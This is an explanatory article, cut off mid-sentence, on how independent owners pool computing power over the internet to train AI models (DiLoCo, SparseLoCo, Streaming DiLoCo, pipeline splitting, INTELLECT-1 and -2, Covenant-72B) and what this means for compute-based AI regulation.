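# Pooled computing power for AI training: how it works, how secure it is, and what it means for oversight

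## What is pooled computing power, and why does it matter to regulators where a model is trained?

Pooled computing power is processing capacity that several independent owners combine over a network to train a single AI model. The owners can be companies, universities or people with a graphics card at home. An early large-scale example is INTELLECT-1, a language model that the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners completed in 2024. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that 30 independent providers contributed machines across five countries, joining and leaving during training, and that at most 112 Nvidia H100 processors ran at once.

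Unlike models trained with pooled computing power, most large models are trained by a single company, in one very large data centre or in several that it links together. People who write rules for advanced AI have tended to assume this, so under their rules an authority looks for a site, a quantity of hardware and a company responsible for both.

### What a training run does

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. The weights are random when training begins, so the first predictions are useless. The processors take a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and compute the model's predictions (the forward pass). They compare the predictions with the real text, work backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the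 backward pass), and shift every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. They then repeat the process with the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needed about 235,000 of these updates to get through 14.8 trillion tokens, according to a calculation in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. This long phase, called pre-training, gives a model its general knowledge. Later phases, such as fine-tuning, turn it into a chatbot or another product.

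The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Hardware speed has a confusingly similar unit, FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to the car's speed. For language models a short formula gives a fair estimate of the total:

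C = 6ND

Here C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes twice as many operations, which makes six in total. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters (10¹⁰) and was trained on 1 trillion tokens (10¹²), so its pre-training took about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes "high impact capabilities" in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 170 times as much. The formula leaves out fine-tuning and abandoned trial runs. For models that use only part of their parameters for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3, N is the number of active parameters.

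No single chip could do this work in a useful time. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and INTELLECT-1's processors achieved around 40 per cent of their peak. At that rate, one H100 would have needed almost five years, while 112 running without pause would need a little over two weeks. The largest models need far more hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, mentions 10,000 or 100,000 processors for one frontier model.

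The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which each processor (or group of processors) trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the text. The copies differ after one step because each has adjusted to different text. If the processors didn't communicate, they would end up with many separate models, each trained on a small part of the data. So they exchange their updates, average them, and start the next step from identical weights.

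Inside a data centre, specialised cabling makes the exchange fast enough for chips to update one another several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Ordinary internet links are too slow for this. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) works through a case in which machines compute for 4 seconds and then spend 60 seconds exchanging results, so they do useful work 6.25 per cent of the time. Delays on this scale kept large runs inside one building. Newer low-communication methods have eased this constraint by letting machines work alone for long stretches. INTELLECT-1's nodes, for example, trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges.

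### Merging machines and sharing them out

People combined computers over the internet long before anyone trained a language model that way. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, had about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary ones at its peak, and was the first pool to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Kryś and colleagues cite it as a precedent but warn against applying the figure to AI, where the workload is very different. Each volunteer's computer could simulate its own piece of the problem and send back the result without communicating with the others. A commercial cloud is similar in that thousands of customers run unrelated jobs in the same data centre.

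Owners who share out their machines among ten thousand unconnected training jobs of 10¹⁹ FLOP each get ten thousand small models, while merging the same machines into one run produces a single model trained with 10²³ FLOP. A rule that sorts models by their training total would treat the two outcomes quite differently. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which many machines only produce trial answers for the model to learn from. It belongs with merging because all that work contributes to one model.

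### How many owners, how many places

Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by how many parties contribute computing power and how many locations it sits in. Grok 3 had one contributor, xAI, and one location. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 also had one contributor each, OpenAI and Google, but used several data centres. Neither company has published the distances between its sites. INTELLECT-1 had many contributors in many places. The remaining combination, several parties bringing their machines to one site, has only a question mark in the paper's diagram. Investors sometimes own a data centre jointly, but a single company normally directs the work in it.

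"Owner" here means whoever controls the machines, even if they rent them. OpenAI rents most of its capacity, so most of the hardware used to train GPT-4.5 belonged to someone else. It still counts as a one-party run because one organisation decided what every machine did.

Large companies and pools also have different motives for spreading out a training run. Large companies do it because electricity is short. Kryś and colleagues put the biggest runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain at one site. Contributors to a pool mostly lack a large data centre, and many of the projects say they want to build collectively owned models that can rival those of the big firms.

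Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Kryś and colleagues propose "distributed" for the GPT-4.5 case and "decentralised" for the INTELLECT-1 case, but others have not adopted this distinction. In *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call both "decentralized", then distinguish between organisational and community-driven kinds. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses the word for a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which is clearly a project for a giant company. The terms "multi-site training" and "pooled training" avoid this confusion.

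| Owners | Places | Term | Kryś and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Single-site training | Centralised | Centralised | Grok 3 |
| One | Several | Multi-site training | Distributed | Organisational decentralisation | GPT-4.5 |
| Several | Several | Pooled training | Decentralised | Community-driven decentralisation | INTELLECT-1 |
| Several | One | None in use | Hypothetical | Not discussed | None |

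"Pooled" does not mean quite the same as "decentralised", which Kryś and colleagues define as having no central coordinating entity. "Pooled" refers only to ownership, so a pooled project can have any degree of central control. INTELLECT-1, Kryś and colleagues' own example of decentralised training, did not quite meet their definition. Its nodes sent a signal to a master record every two seconds, and the software dropped any node that sent no signal for six seconds. They acknowledge that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised.

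### Why regulators chose computing power

A regulator that wants to know who is building the most capable AI could monitor researchers, data, algorithms or hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for monitoring hardware. A chip is a physical object with limited capacity, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a public dataset or algorithm.

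Large sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centres from satellite images and permits, and by late 2026 it covered 96 of them. The largest by computing capacity, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI reckons that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the biggest sites are becoming more conspicuous. But its public tracking covered 44 per cent of global AI computing capacity in September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*, and an image of a building doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding this out would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use the chips, which raises privacy concerns.

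A few firms own most of the hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds.

Analysts can also count chips, and because chip models differ, they convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this by comparing peak speeds. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

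Regulators have a further reason to act while a model is in training. Training a frontier model still requires a big installation, but Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of processors can run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the top open models are also easy to copy, at around one terabyte, so finding every computer that runs a copy is extremely difficult.

Computing power remains a crude guide to how dangerous a model is. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) defends it as an initial filter because it correlates with capability and can be measured early and verified by outsiders. Heim also calls it an imperfect proxy for risk, and wants evaluations of the model itself to determine which precautions it needs. Pistillo and colleagues add that some specialised models in biology or chemistry may need so little computing power to train that a threshold would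 not restrain them in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a broader objection from Mueller, who sees nothing in AI that sets it apart from other computing spread over many machines. On this view, a government could regulate AI as a whole only by controlling all the networks and computers it might run on, which Mueller doesn't think is realistic.

### Training, cluster and access thresholds

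Rules based on computing power can apply to a model, to hardware or to a customer, and that choice determines who must act and when.

A **training threshold** applies to a model once its training has used more than a stated number of FLOP. It is meant to identify the models most likely to have dangerous abilities, regardless of the hardware they were trained on. The developer is normally responsible for the resulting duties, such as notifying an authority or testing the model.

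A **cluster threshold** applies to any group of processors above a stated combined speed or memory, whatever the owner uses it for. It is meant to help regulators locate the installations that could carry out a large training run before anybody starts one. The size of a run and the time allowed for it determine how large a cluster it needs. At 40 per cent of peak speed, finishing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s, so an authority that knows where clusters of that size are has a fair idea of where such a run could happen. Barnett relies on this connection in a plan for restraining AI development. States would prohibit training above a FLOP limit and move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres to stop anyone from carrying out a prohibited run unobserved.

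An **access threshold** applies when a customer gets access to more than a stated amount of capacity, and it usually puts the duty on the provider. It is needed because the owners and users of hardware are often different companies. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent from cloud firms. A register of hardware owners alone would therefore show Amazon or Microsoft and could miss the developer.

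In their simplest form, all these rules assume that a large run happens in one place and that one company is responsible for it. Multi-site training undermines the first assumption, but a regulator can still go to a company like OpenAI or Google, which knows the run's total computation and can report it. Pooled training also makes it unclear who is responsible. INTELLECT-1's 14 simultaneous nodes averaged eight H100s each, far too few to stand out as a frontier cluster, and no contributor trained the model alone.

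Epoch AI notes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the assumption behind cluster-level visibility as "increasingly fragile". Kryś and colleagues are less worried about the frontier itself, because they expect the largest data-centre companies to keep their lead. INTELLECT-1 was small, and an authority with questions about it could have called its organiser, Prime Intellect. The assumption would fail outright for a much larger pool with no organiser to contact.

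## How can computers with different owners train one model over the internet?

The main obstacle is the speed of ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). The cabling between machines in a data centre can carry up to 3.2 terabits per second, as Jaghouar and colleagues note, which is more than 50,000 times as much. Suppose the nodes of a pool kept to the data-centre routine and averaged their updates after every step. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, Epoch AI calculates the time they would spend on communication alone:

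- **Updates needed:** 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000
- **Data per update:** 671 billion parameters × 32 bits × 2 (one upload and one download) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹³ bits
- **Time per update:** 4.3 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days
- **Time for the whole run:** 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

On the same assumptions, nodes could finish each exchange within ten minutes only if the model had at most 600 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

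Pools get around this by exchanging updates less often, making each update smaller, or continuing to compute while the data travels. Some projects instead divide the work differently, so that each node holds only a few of the model's layers or only generates training data for other machines.

### Exchanging updates less often

The oldest remedy is to let each node take many training steps alone before it communicates. Researchers call this local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure. The version that most pools build on is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle with these steps:

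1. All nodes start from identical weights, θ.
2. Each node trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference, Δ, is its pseudo-gradient, which sums up everything the node learned in those H steps.
4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients and use the result to update the starting weights.
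5. Every node loads the updated weights, and the cycle begins again.

The simplest way to carry out the fourth step is to subtract the average pseudo-gradient from θ, which amounts to averaging the nodes' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, a running total of earlier averages:

m ← βm + Δ̄

θ ← θ − α(Δ̄ + βm)

Here Δ̄ is the average pseudo-gradient, m the running total, β a number below 1 that reduces the influence of older rounds, and α the size of the step. If successive pseudo-gradients point in the same direction, the weights move further that way. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* that removing the momentum from DiLoCo considerably raised the final loss (the model's average prediction error) of a 512-million-parameter model, from 2.76 to 2.87.

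With H = 500, nodes communicate 500 times less often. Douillard and colleagues tested this by training a 150-million-parameter model on eight nodes, starting from a partly trained model. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss; lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while eight machines that exchanged updates at every step and processed the same amount of data reached 15.30. A single machine that took eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but needed eight times as long.

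In that experiment, the long gaps between exchanges did not reduce the model's quality, but later results are less favourable. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), a replication that extended the method to 1.1 billion parameters, gives a perplexity of 10.76 for four nodes with 125 local steps, against 10.52 for exchange at every step. Quality also falls as the interval grows, because the copies drift further apart between exchanges. In the original tests, perplexity was 2.9 per cent higher with 1,000 local steps than with 50. The loss of quality also grows with the number of nodes.

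For the DeepSeek-V3 example, 500 local steps would cut communication time from 5,000 years to a little over ten years. But DiLoCo doesn't reduce memory use. Each node must still store the whole model and the statistics that AdamW, the usual training algorithm, keeps about every weight. At 32-bit precision this takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 120 gigabytes for a model with 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo therefore suits a pool whose members each contribute a server with several data-centre chips. A member with one home graphics card could join only if the model were small.

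### Making each update smaller

Two techniques are commonly used to shrink a pseudo-gradient. Quantisation stores each value with fewer bits. Sparsification sends only some of the values, such as the k values furthest from zero in the "top-k" form. Both techniques lose information, so many methods add error feedback, in which a node stores whatever it did not send and adds it to the next round's update.

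SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues propose, combines all of this with local steps. In each round, a node that has just computed its pseudo-gradient Δ does the following:

a = βe + Δ

s = Q(Top-k(a))

e ← a − s

The buffer e holds what the node left unsent in earlier rounds. The node lets the buffer fade slightly (β is 0.95) and adds the new pseudo-gradient to get a. It picks the k largest values of a, quantises them with the function Q, and sends the result, s. Whatever remains goes back into the buffer. All nodes then average the messages they have received and update the shared weights:

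θ ← θ − α × average(s)

The buffer lets small but persistent changes be sent eventually. For example, if a model has four weights and each node sends only one value per round, a node with the pseudo-gradient (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3) sends 0.5 for the first weight and stores (0, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3) in the buffer. If the next pseudo-gradient is the same, the node adds it to 95 per cent of the buffer and gets (0.5, 0.39, −0.195, 0.585). The fourth value is now the largest, so the node sends that one.

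The quantiser divides the range of the selected values into four equal bins and replaces each value with the average of its bin, so each value needs only two bits. In the tests, two bits per value gave the same loss as 32, but one bit ruined the model.

A node that sends only selected values must also tell the others where they belong. SparseLoCo cuts the model into blocks of 4,096 values and makes its selection within each block, so a position takes 12 bits (2¹² = 4,096). Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a 72-billion-parameter model that a pool trained with k = 64. For each block, the saving is:

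- **Everything at full precision:** 4,096 values × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- **SparseLoCo:** 64 values × (12 + 2) bits = 896 bits
- **Ratio:** 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

Twelve of those 14 bits encode a position. In theory about 7.4 bits would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that an encoding close to this limit took too much extra work, so they kept using 12.

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model with eight nodes and 10 billion tokens:

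| Method | Number of exchanges | Data per exchange | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 15 local steps | 163 | 512 MB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values sent | 163 | 17.2 MB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values sent | 163 | 5.5 MB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo produced a better model than DiLoCo while sending far less data, with only 3.12 per cent of the values in each update sent. Sarfi and colleagues think the buffer replaces DiLoCo's momentum, since it also accumulates the results of earlier rounds. Their experiments with the share of values sent fit this explanation. When nodes sent almost nothing, the model was worse because too little information was shared. When they sent almost everything, the buffer was nearly empty and the model did about as badly as under DiLoCo without momentum. The best share lay in between, and rose as the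 local phases grew longer.

The setting that gives the 146-fold saving sends 1.56 per cent of the values. In the same small test, its loss was 2.74, which was worse than exchange at every step but better than DiLoCo. The advantage over DiLoCo was smaller in a test with 2 billion parameters, 16 nodes and 50 local steps, with losses of 2.36 for SparseLoCo, 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for exchange at every step.

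With this compression, uploading one update of the DeepSeek-V3 example at 60 Mbps would take about 41 minutes instead of four days. All uploads together would take 13 days with 500 local steps, or about seven months with 30 local steps, the number used for Covenant-72B. Nodes that use SparseLoCo usually download every other node's message and do the averaging themselves, so the amount each one downloads grows with the size of the pool. This is tolerable on connections that download faster than they upload, as most home connections do. But every node still has to hold the entire model, which again requires servers if the model is large.

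### INTELLECT-1 as a worked example

INTELLECT-1 used only two of these techniques, local steps and 8-bit quantisation, so its arithmetic is easy to follow. Its nodes worked for 38 minutes between exchanges and completed 100 local steps in that time, at about 23 seconds per step.

The nodes averaged their pseudo-gradients in a ring. Each node passed pieces of its update to its neighbour, which added its own values and passed the sum on, until every node had the complete average. Each node in such a ring uploads about twice the size of the update. The slowest link limits the speed of the whole ring, so a background program kept measuring the connections and looked for the order of nodes that made the slowest link as fast as possible.

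The available bandwidth between nodes ranged from 500 Mbps to 4 gigabits per second. At 500 Mbps, the arithmetic looks like this:

- **Exchange at every step, 32 bits per value:** 10 billion parameters × 32 bits × 2 ÷ 500 Mbps ≈ 21 minutes of communication for every 23 seconds of work
- **Exchange every 100 steps, 8 bits per value:** 10 billion × 8 bits × 2 ÷ 500 Mbps ≈ 5 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of work

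In the first case the processors would have been busy less than 2 per cent of the time. The local steps cut the traffic 100-fold and the lower precision cut it another fourfold, for a total reduction of 400-fold.

Real exchanges took somewhat longer than five minutes. Epoch AI gives 7 minutes, and Lidin and colleagues give 8.3. The project's own report, by Jaghouar and colleagues, gives 1 to 7 minutes in one place and about 10 minutes for worldwide training in another, but its measurements show a median of 469 seconds (7.8 minutes) across nodes in America, Europe and Asia. Whether an exchange took 7 or 8.3 minutes hardly affects the result, since processors worked 84 per cent of the time in the first case and 82 per cent in the second. Geography mattered more. Among nodes within the United States, the median exchange took 103 seconds and the processors were busy almost 96 per cent of the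 time.

Pre-training lasted 42 days, starting with four nodes and growing to 14. A new node first had to copy the current state of the model from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The team tried letting the other nodes keep training while a new node copied the model, but saw small jumps in the new nodes' loss, so they paused the whole run instead. It did little harm when a single node left, but when four of twelve dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy.

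It is hard to say how much the method reduced INTELLECT-1's quality, because nobody trained the same model on the same data in a single data centre. The nearest comparisons are two older Meta models trained on the same number of tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent, between LLaMA-7B (35.1) and LLaMA-13B (46.9). On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a short passage, it scored 72.3 per cent, below both. The three models were trained on different data, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet.

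### Working while the data travels

INTELLECT-1's nodes stood idle during each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, a later method from Google, removes most of this waiting. It makes three changes to the original DiLoCo (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*).

The computers divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronise the fragments at different times. With two fragments, each synchronised every 100 local steps, for example, the computers exchange the first fragment after steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second after steps 150, 250 and 350. This spreads the same total amount of data over time, so a model with 24 layers and three layers per fragment needs only an eighth of the peak bandwidth required to synchronise all the layers at once.

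Nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the shared version arrives, a node's own copy of that fragment has moved on by a few steps, so the node blends the two:

θ = αθ(own) + (1 − α)θ(shared)

This is a plain average when α = 0.5, while at α = 0 the node discards the changes it made to the fragment in the meantime. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent. The paper recommends a limit of five steps because longer delays save little additional time.

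The third change is to send values in 4 bits, which had no visible effect on quality. Leaving some values out did reduce quality in the Streaming DiLoCo tests, but it worked well for Sarfi and colleagues. A likely reason is that Streaming DiLoCo has no buffer for what a node leaves out. The two methods can be combined. Sarfi and colleagues used SparseLoCo to synchronise a 1-billion-parameter model in three fragments, and got the same loss as without fragments at a third of the peak traffic.

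For their main comparison, Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. Exchange at every step and Streaming DiLoCo both ended with a loss of 2.45, but Streaming DiLoCo moved only 11 terabytes between the two groups of processors, compared with 4,418 for exchange at every step. The researchers estimate that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, training would have taken just under 9 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with exchange at every step. It would have taken 6.75 hours if communication took no time.

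The method caused almost no loss of quality in these experiments, but they used only two nodes. It also needs much more bandwidth than homes have. In a simulation with models of up to 100 billion parameters, it kept processors busy 95 per cent of the time on links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, whereas exchange at every step needed up to 300 gigabits per second. A company that trains across several data centres can easily obtain such links, as can a pool of well-connected servers. Because the method tolerates delay, a slower machine in a mixed pool can deliver its update a few steps late without holding up the rest. Epoch AI estimates that hiding INTELLECT-1's exchanges in this way would have allowed a model about twice as large on the same connections.

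### Splitting the model's layers among nodes

All the methods described so far give every node a full copy of the model, which excludes most people with a single graphics card. The alternative is to divide the model among the nodes. In pipeline parallelism, one node holds the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. The first node processes a batch of text and sends its results, called activations, to the second, which runs them through its layers and passes the new results on. After the last layer, the nodes send corrections back through the chain, and each node adjusts the layers it holds.

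No node then needs enough memory for the whole model or ever has all of its weights. But the nodes depend on one another at every step, so if one disappears, its pipeline stops working. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with temporary pipelines. Several nodes can serve the same stage, and the software assembles pipelines from them at random and redistributes nodes among the stages when some fail. The researchers used this method to train a language model with 1 billion parameters, which were reused across layers. Without that reuse, the model would have had about 13 billion. They trained it on cheap cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any moment, with network speeds below 200 Mbps.

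Larger models make this easier, an effect Ryabinin and colleagues call the square-cube law. Doubling a model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token) doubles the data a node has to send per token but roughly quadruples the computation it has to do, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

Even so, activations are slow to send over a home connection. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a passage of 1,024 tokens, each handover at 16 bits per value is 67 megabits, which takes 0.84 seconds at 80 Mbps, and a batch contains many passages. The compression methods for pseudo-gradients don't help much here. Averaging cancels out small errors in pseudo-gradients, but an error in an activation goes straight into the next layer, and the errors build up along the chain. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) tested top-k selection, quantisation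 and a third standard method at very high compression, and none produced a model that learned properly.

Their own solution relies on the structure of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and this total is what a node has to pass on. Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict the weights that write to the total, so that everything the layers add stays within a small "subspace", which 40 numbers per token can describe instead of 4,096. All nodes store the same conversion table, U, with 4,096 rows and 40 columns. They also store the fixed part of the total, F, which depends only on which tokens the passage contains and in what order. The sender computes

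X(sent) = (X − F)U

and the receiver restores the original with

X = X(sent)Uᵀ + F

where X is the running total and Uᵀ is U with rows and columns swapped. Nothing is lost, since X − F never had more than 40 independent components. The 67 megabits shrink to about 0.66, roughly a hundredth. The corrections on the way back fit through the same table. Every 500 steps or so, the nodes adjust U slightly so that the subspace follows what the model is learning.

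The method restricts the model, which can no longer use all the combinations of weights that an ordinary one could. So far this has done no measurable harm. A 640-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.53, against 12.61 for an unrestricted model in a data centre. Another test trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 64 processors in four regions of the world, with connections of 60 to 350 Mbps and neighbouring layers always in different regions. It trained as fast as the same model within one region, and without compression it was 13 times slower. These were rented cloud machines, though, and 12 billion tokens is about 1 per cent of what INTELLECT-1 was trained on. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test, a public run that used the method to train Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens and ended close to a data-centre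 reference.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls this form of training "now well established", which is a strong claim given that the main evidence comes from one start-up, Pluralis Research. Still, it is the approach that best suits a pool of individuals with one consumer graphics card each, because a contributor needs only enough memory for a few layers and a connection of ordinary speed. It also makes nodes more dependent on each other, which is harder to justify in a pool of big servers.

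### Generating attempts for a central trainer

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to spread across many computers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing power, and the machines that do it don't need to communicate with one another.

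Prime Intellect used this division of labour for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe each round as follows:

1. A trusted central cluster sends the latest weights to relay servers, from which the contributors' machines download them.
2. The contributors' machines generate 16 attempts at each of 256 mathematics or programming problems and upload them. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, with a deduction for missing a requested length.
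3. Other trusted machines check that the contributors really used the right model.
4. The central cluster updates the weights with the attempts that pass.

If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, the model can't learn from comparing them, so the system discards them and requests more. This further increases the contributors' share of the work. They ultimately supplied about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster.

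Sending out the weights, a 62-gigabyte file, took 14 minutes on average. Meanwhile, the contributors kept working with an older version of the model, usually two rounds behind, and the central cluster trained on attempts that had already arrived. In one of the two main experiments, a full batch of checked attempts was ready 22 minutes after each broadcast ended. The cluster also took about 22 minutes to train on each batch, so its processors were seldom idle.

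Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on attempts generated by versions of itself up to four rounds out of date, and its scores rose just as they did without any delay. The full-size model, INTELLECT-2, made modest gains over QwQ-32B, the existing model it started from, which had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8 and its score on a programming test from 66.1 to 67.8, while its score for following instructions fell slightly, from 83.4 to 81.5. It also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of the aims. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute this failure to the short training runs, and they attribute the small gains to the starting model having little room left for improvement.

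This arrangement suits a large, changing pool of unequal computers. Slow computers deliver fewer attempts, and nothing essential is lost when one leaves. Uploads are small because they are mostly text, but downloads are harder. Downloading 62 gigabytes at 60 Mbps would take well over two hours, and the central cluster would have completed several more rounds by then. Contributors therefore need a faster connection, as well as enough memory to run the whole model. The pool also depends on the central cluster, which holds the weights and makes every change to them.

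## Who assembles these pools, and who controls them?

Not every pool has a centre as obvious as INTELLECT-2's. Some are government programmes that only lend out machine time. Others combine hardware from invited partners, or from strangers who contribute in exchange for cryptocurrency or in the hope of owning part of the model.

### Borrowing and renting machine time

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time, data and models that their own institutions may lack. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. By NSF's count, 12 federal agencies and 27 companies, non-profits and philanthropies joined. The cloud provider Voltage Park, for example, contributes computing time and helps the pilot's staff match researchers with suitable machines.

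The pilot was due to end in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), but NSF is now turning it into a lasting programme. In September 2026 it awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. According to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), the centre will coordinate the suppliers, build a single national portal and support users, so the money pays for organisation, not chips. By then the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators, according to Bruch. NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law, although a bipartisan group of senators in 2026 reintroduced a bill to create one, MeriTalk reports.

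Europe's counterpart is EuroHPC, a joint undertaking that buys and runs supercomputers for the EU and participating countries. It offers companies three routes to its AI machines. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes a "Playground" for newcomers, who can start within two working days, and a "Large Scale" route for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU hours within a year (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The third route, the "Fast Lane", provides up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months, and EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days. Scientific projects instead go through peer review, which takes one month for AI work and six for the very largest allocations, according to the EU's space agency (EUSPA, 2026).

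On H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 50,000 GPU hours come to about 7 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than the whole pre-training of INTELLECT-1 used. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. But NAIRR and EuroHPC allocate time for separate jobs rather than merging different owners' hardware into one training run, and the agency knows who applied, for what purpose and for how many hours.

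Rental marketplaces also hand out separate jobs, but with far less paperwork. Owners offer their machines at a price, and customers rent them for any purpose. A customer can add a rented machine to a merged pool elsewhere. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the contributors to the start-up's training runs as people with graphics cards at home, users of the major clouds and small operators on such marketplaces.

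### Invited partners and paid strangers

Merging machines requires more trust, because one faulty or dishonest node can damage everyone's model. Permissioned runs deal with this by choosing their members. INTELLECT-1 worked this way, and so does Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the Psyche Foundation. Choosing members doesn't guarantee a good model. When Lidin and colleagues tested a Consilience checkpoint trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, it scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, where guessing among the four answers gives 25 per cent.

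A permissionless pool needs another way to attract useful members and keep out harmful ones. Bittensor, a network built on a blockchain (a ledger kept jointly by many computers), uses payments. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active "subnets", each with its own task and up to 256 participants. "Miners" supply the processors and do the work, and "validators" score it. The network continually creates new units of its currency, TAO, and pays them out according to the scores: 41 per cent to miners, 41 per cent to validators and 18 per cent to the subnet's owner.

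Most of Bittensor's tasks, such as generating images or collecting data, consist of separate jobs, but Subnet 3 pooled its miners' machines to train Covenant-72B.

Pluralis' *A Third Path* proposes that people who supply computing power should become part-owners of the finished model and earn money when others use it. Someone with a good idea could then attract computing power without paying for it in advance. The arrangement only works if no participant can ever obtain all the weights, since anyone with a full copy could run the model without paying. For now this is a plan. In the company's largest run, contributors could see a score for their work and their place in a public ranking.

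### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI, a company that built its training system on Bittensor, presented Covenant-72B in March 2026 with researchers from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1.

Nobody had to approve a new participant, but the hardware requirement excluded almost everyone. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, a newer and faster chip than the H100, because each trained a complete copy of the model. A round went as follows:

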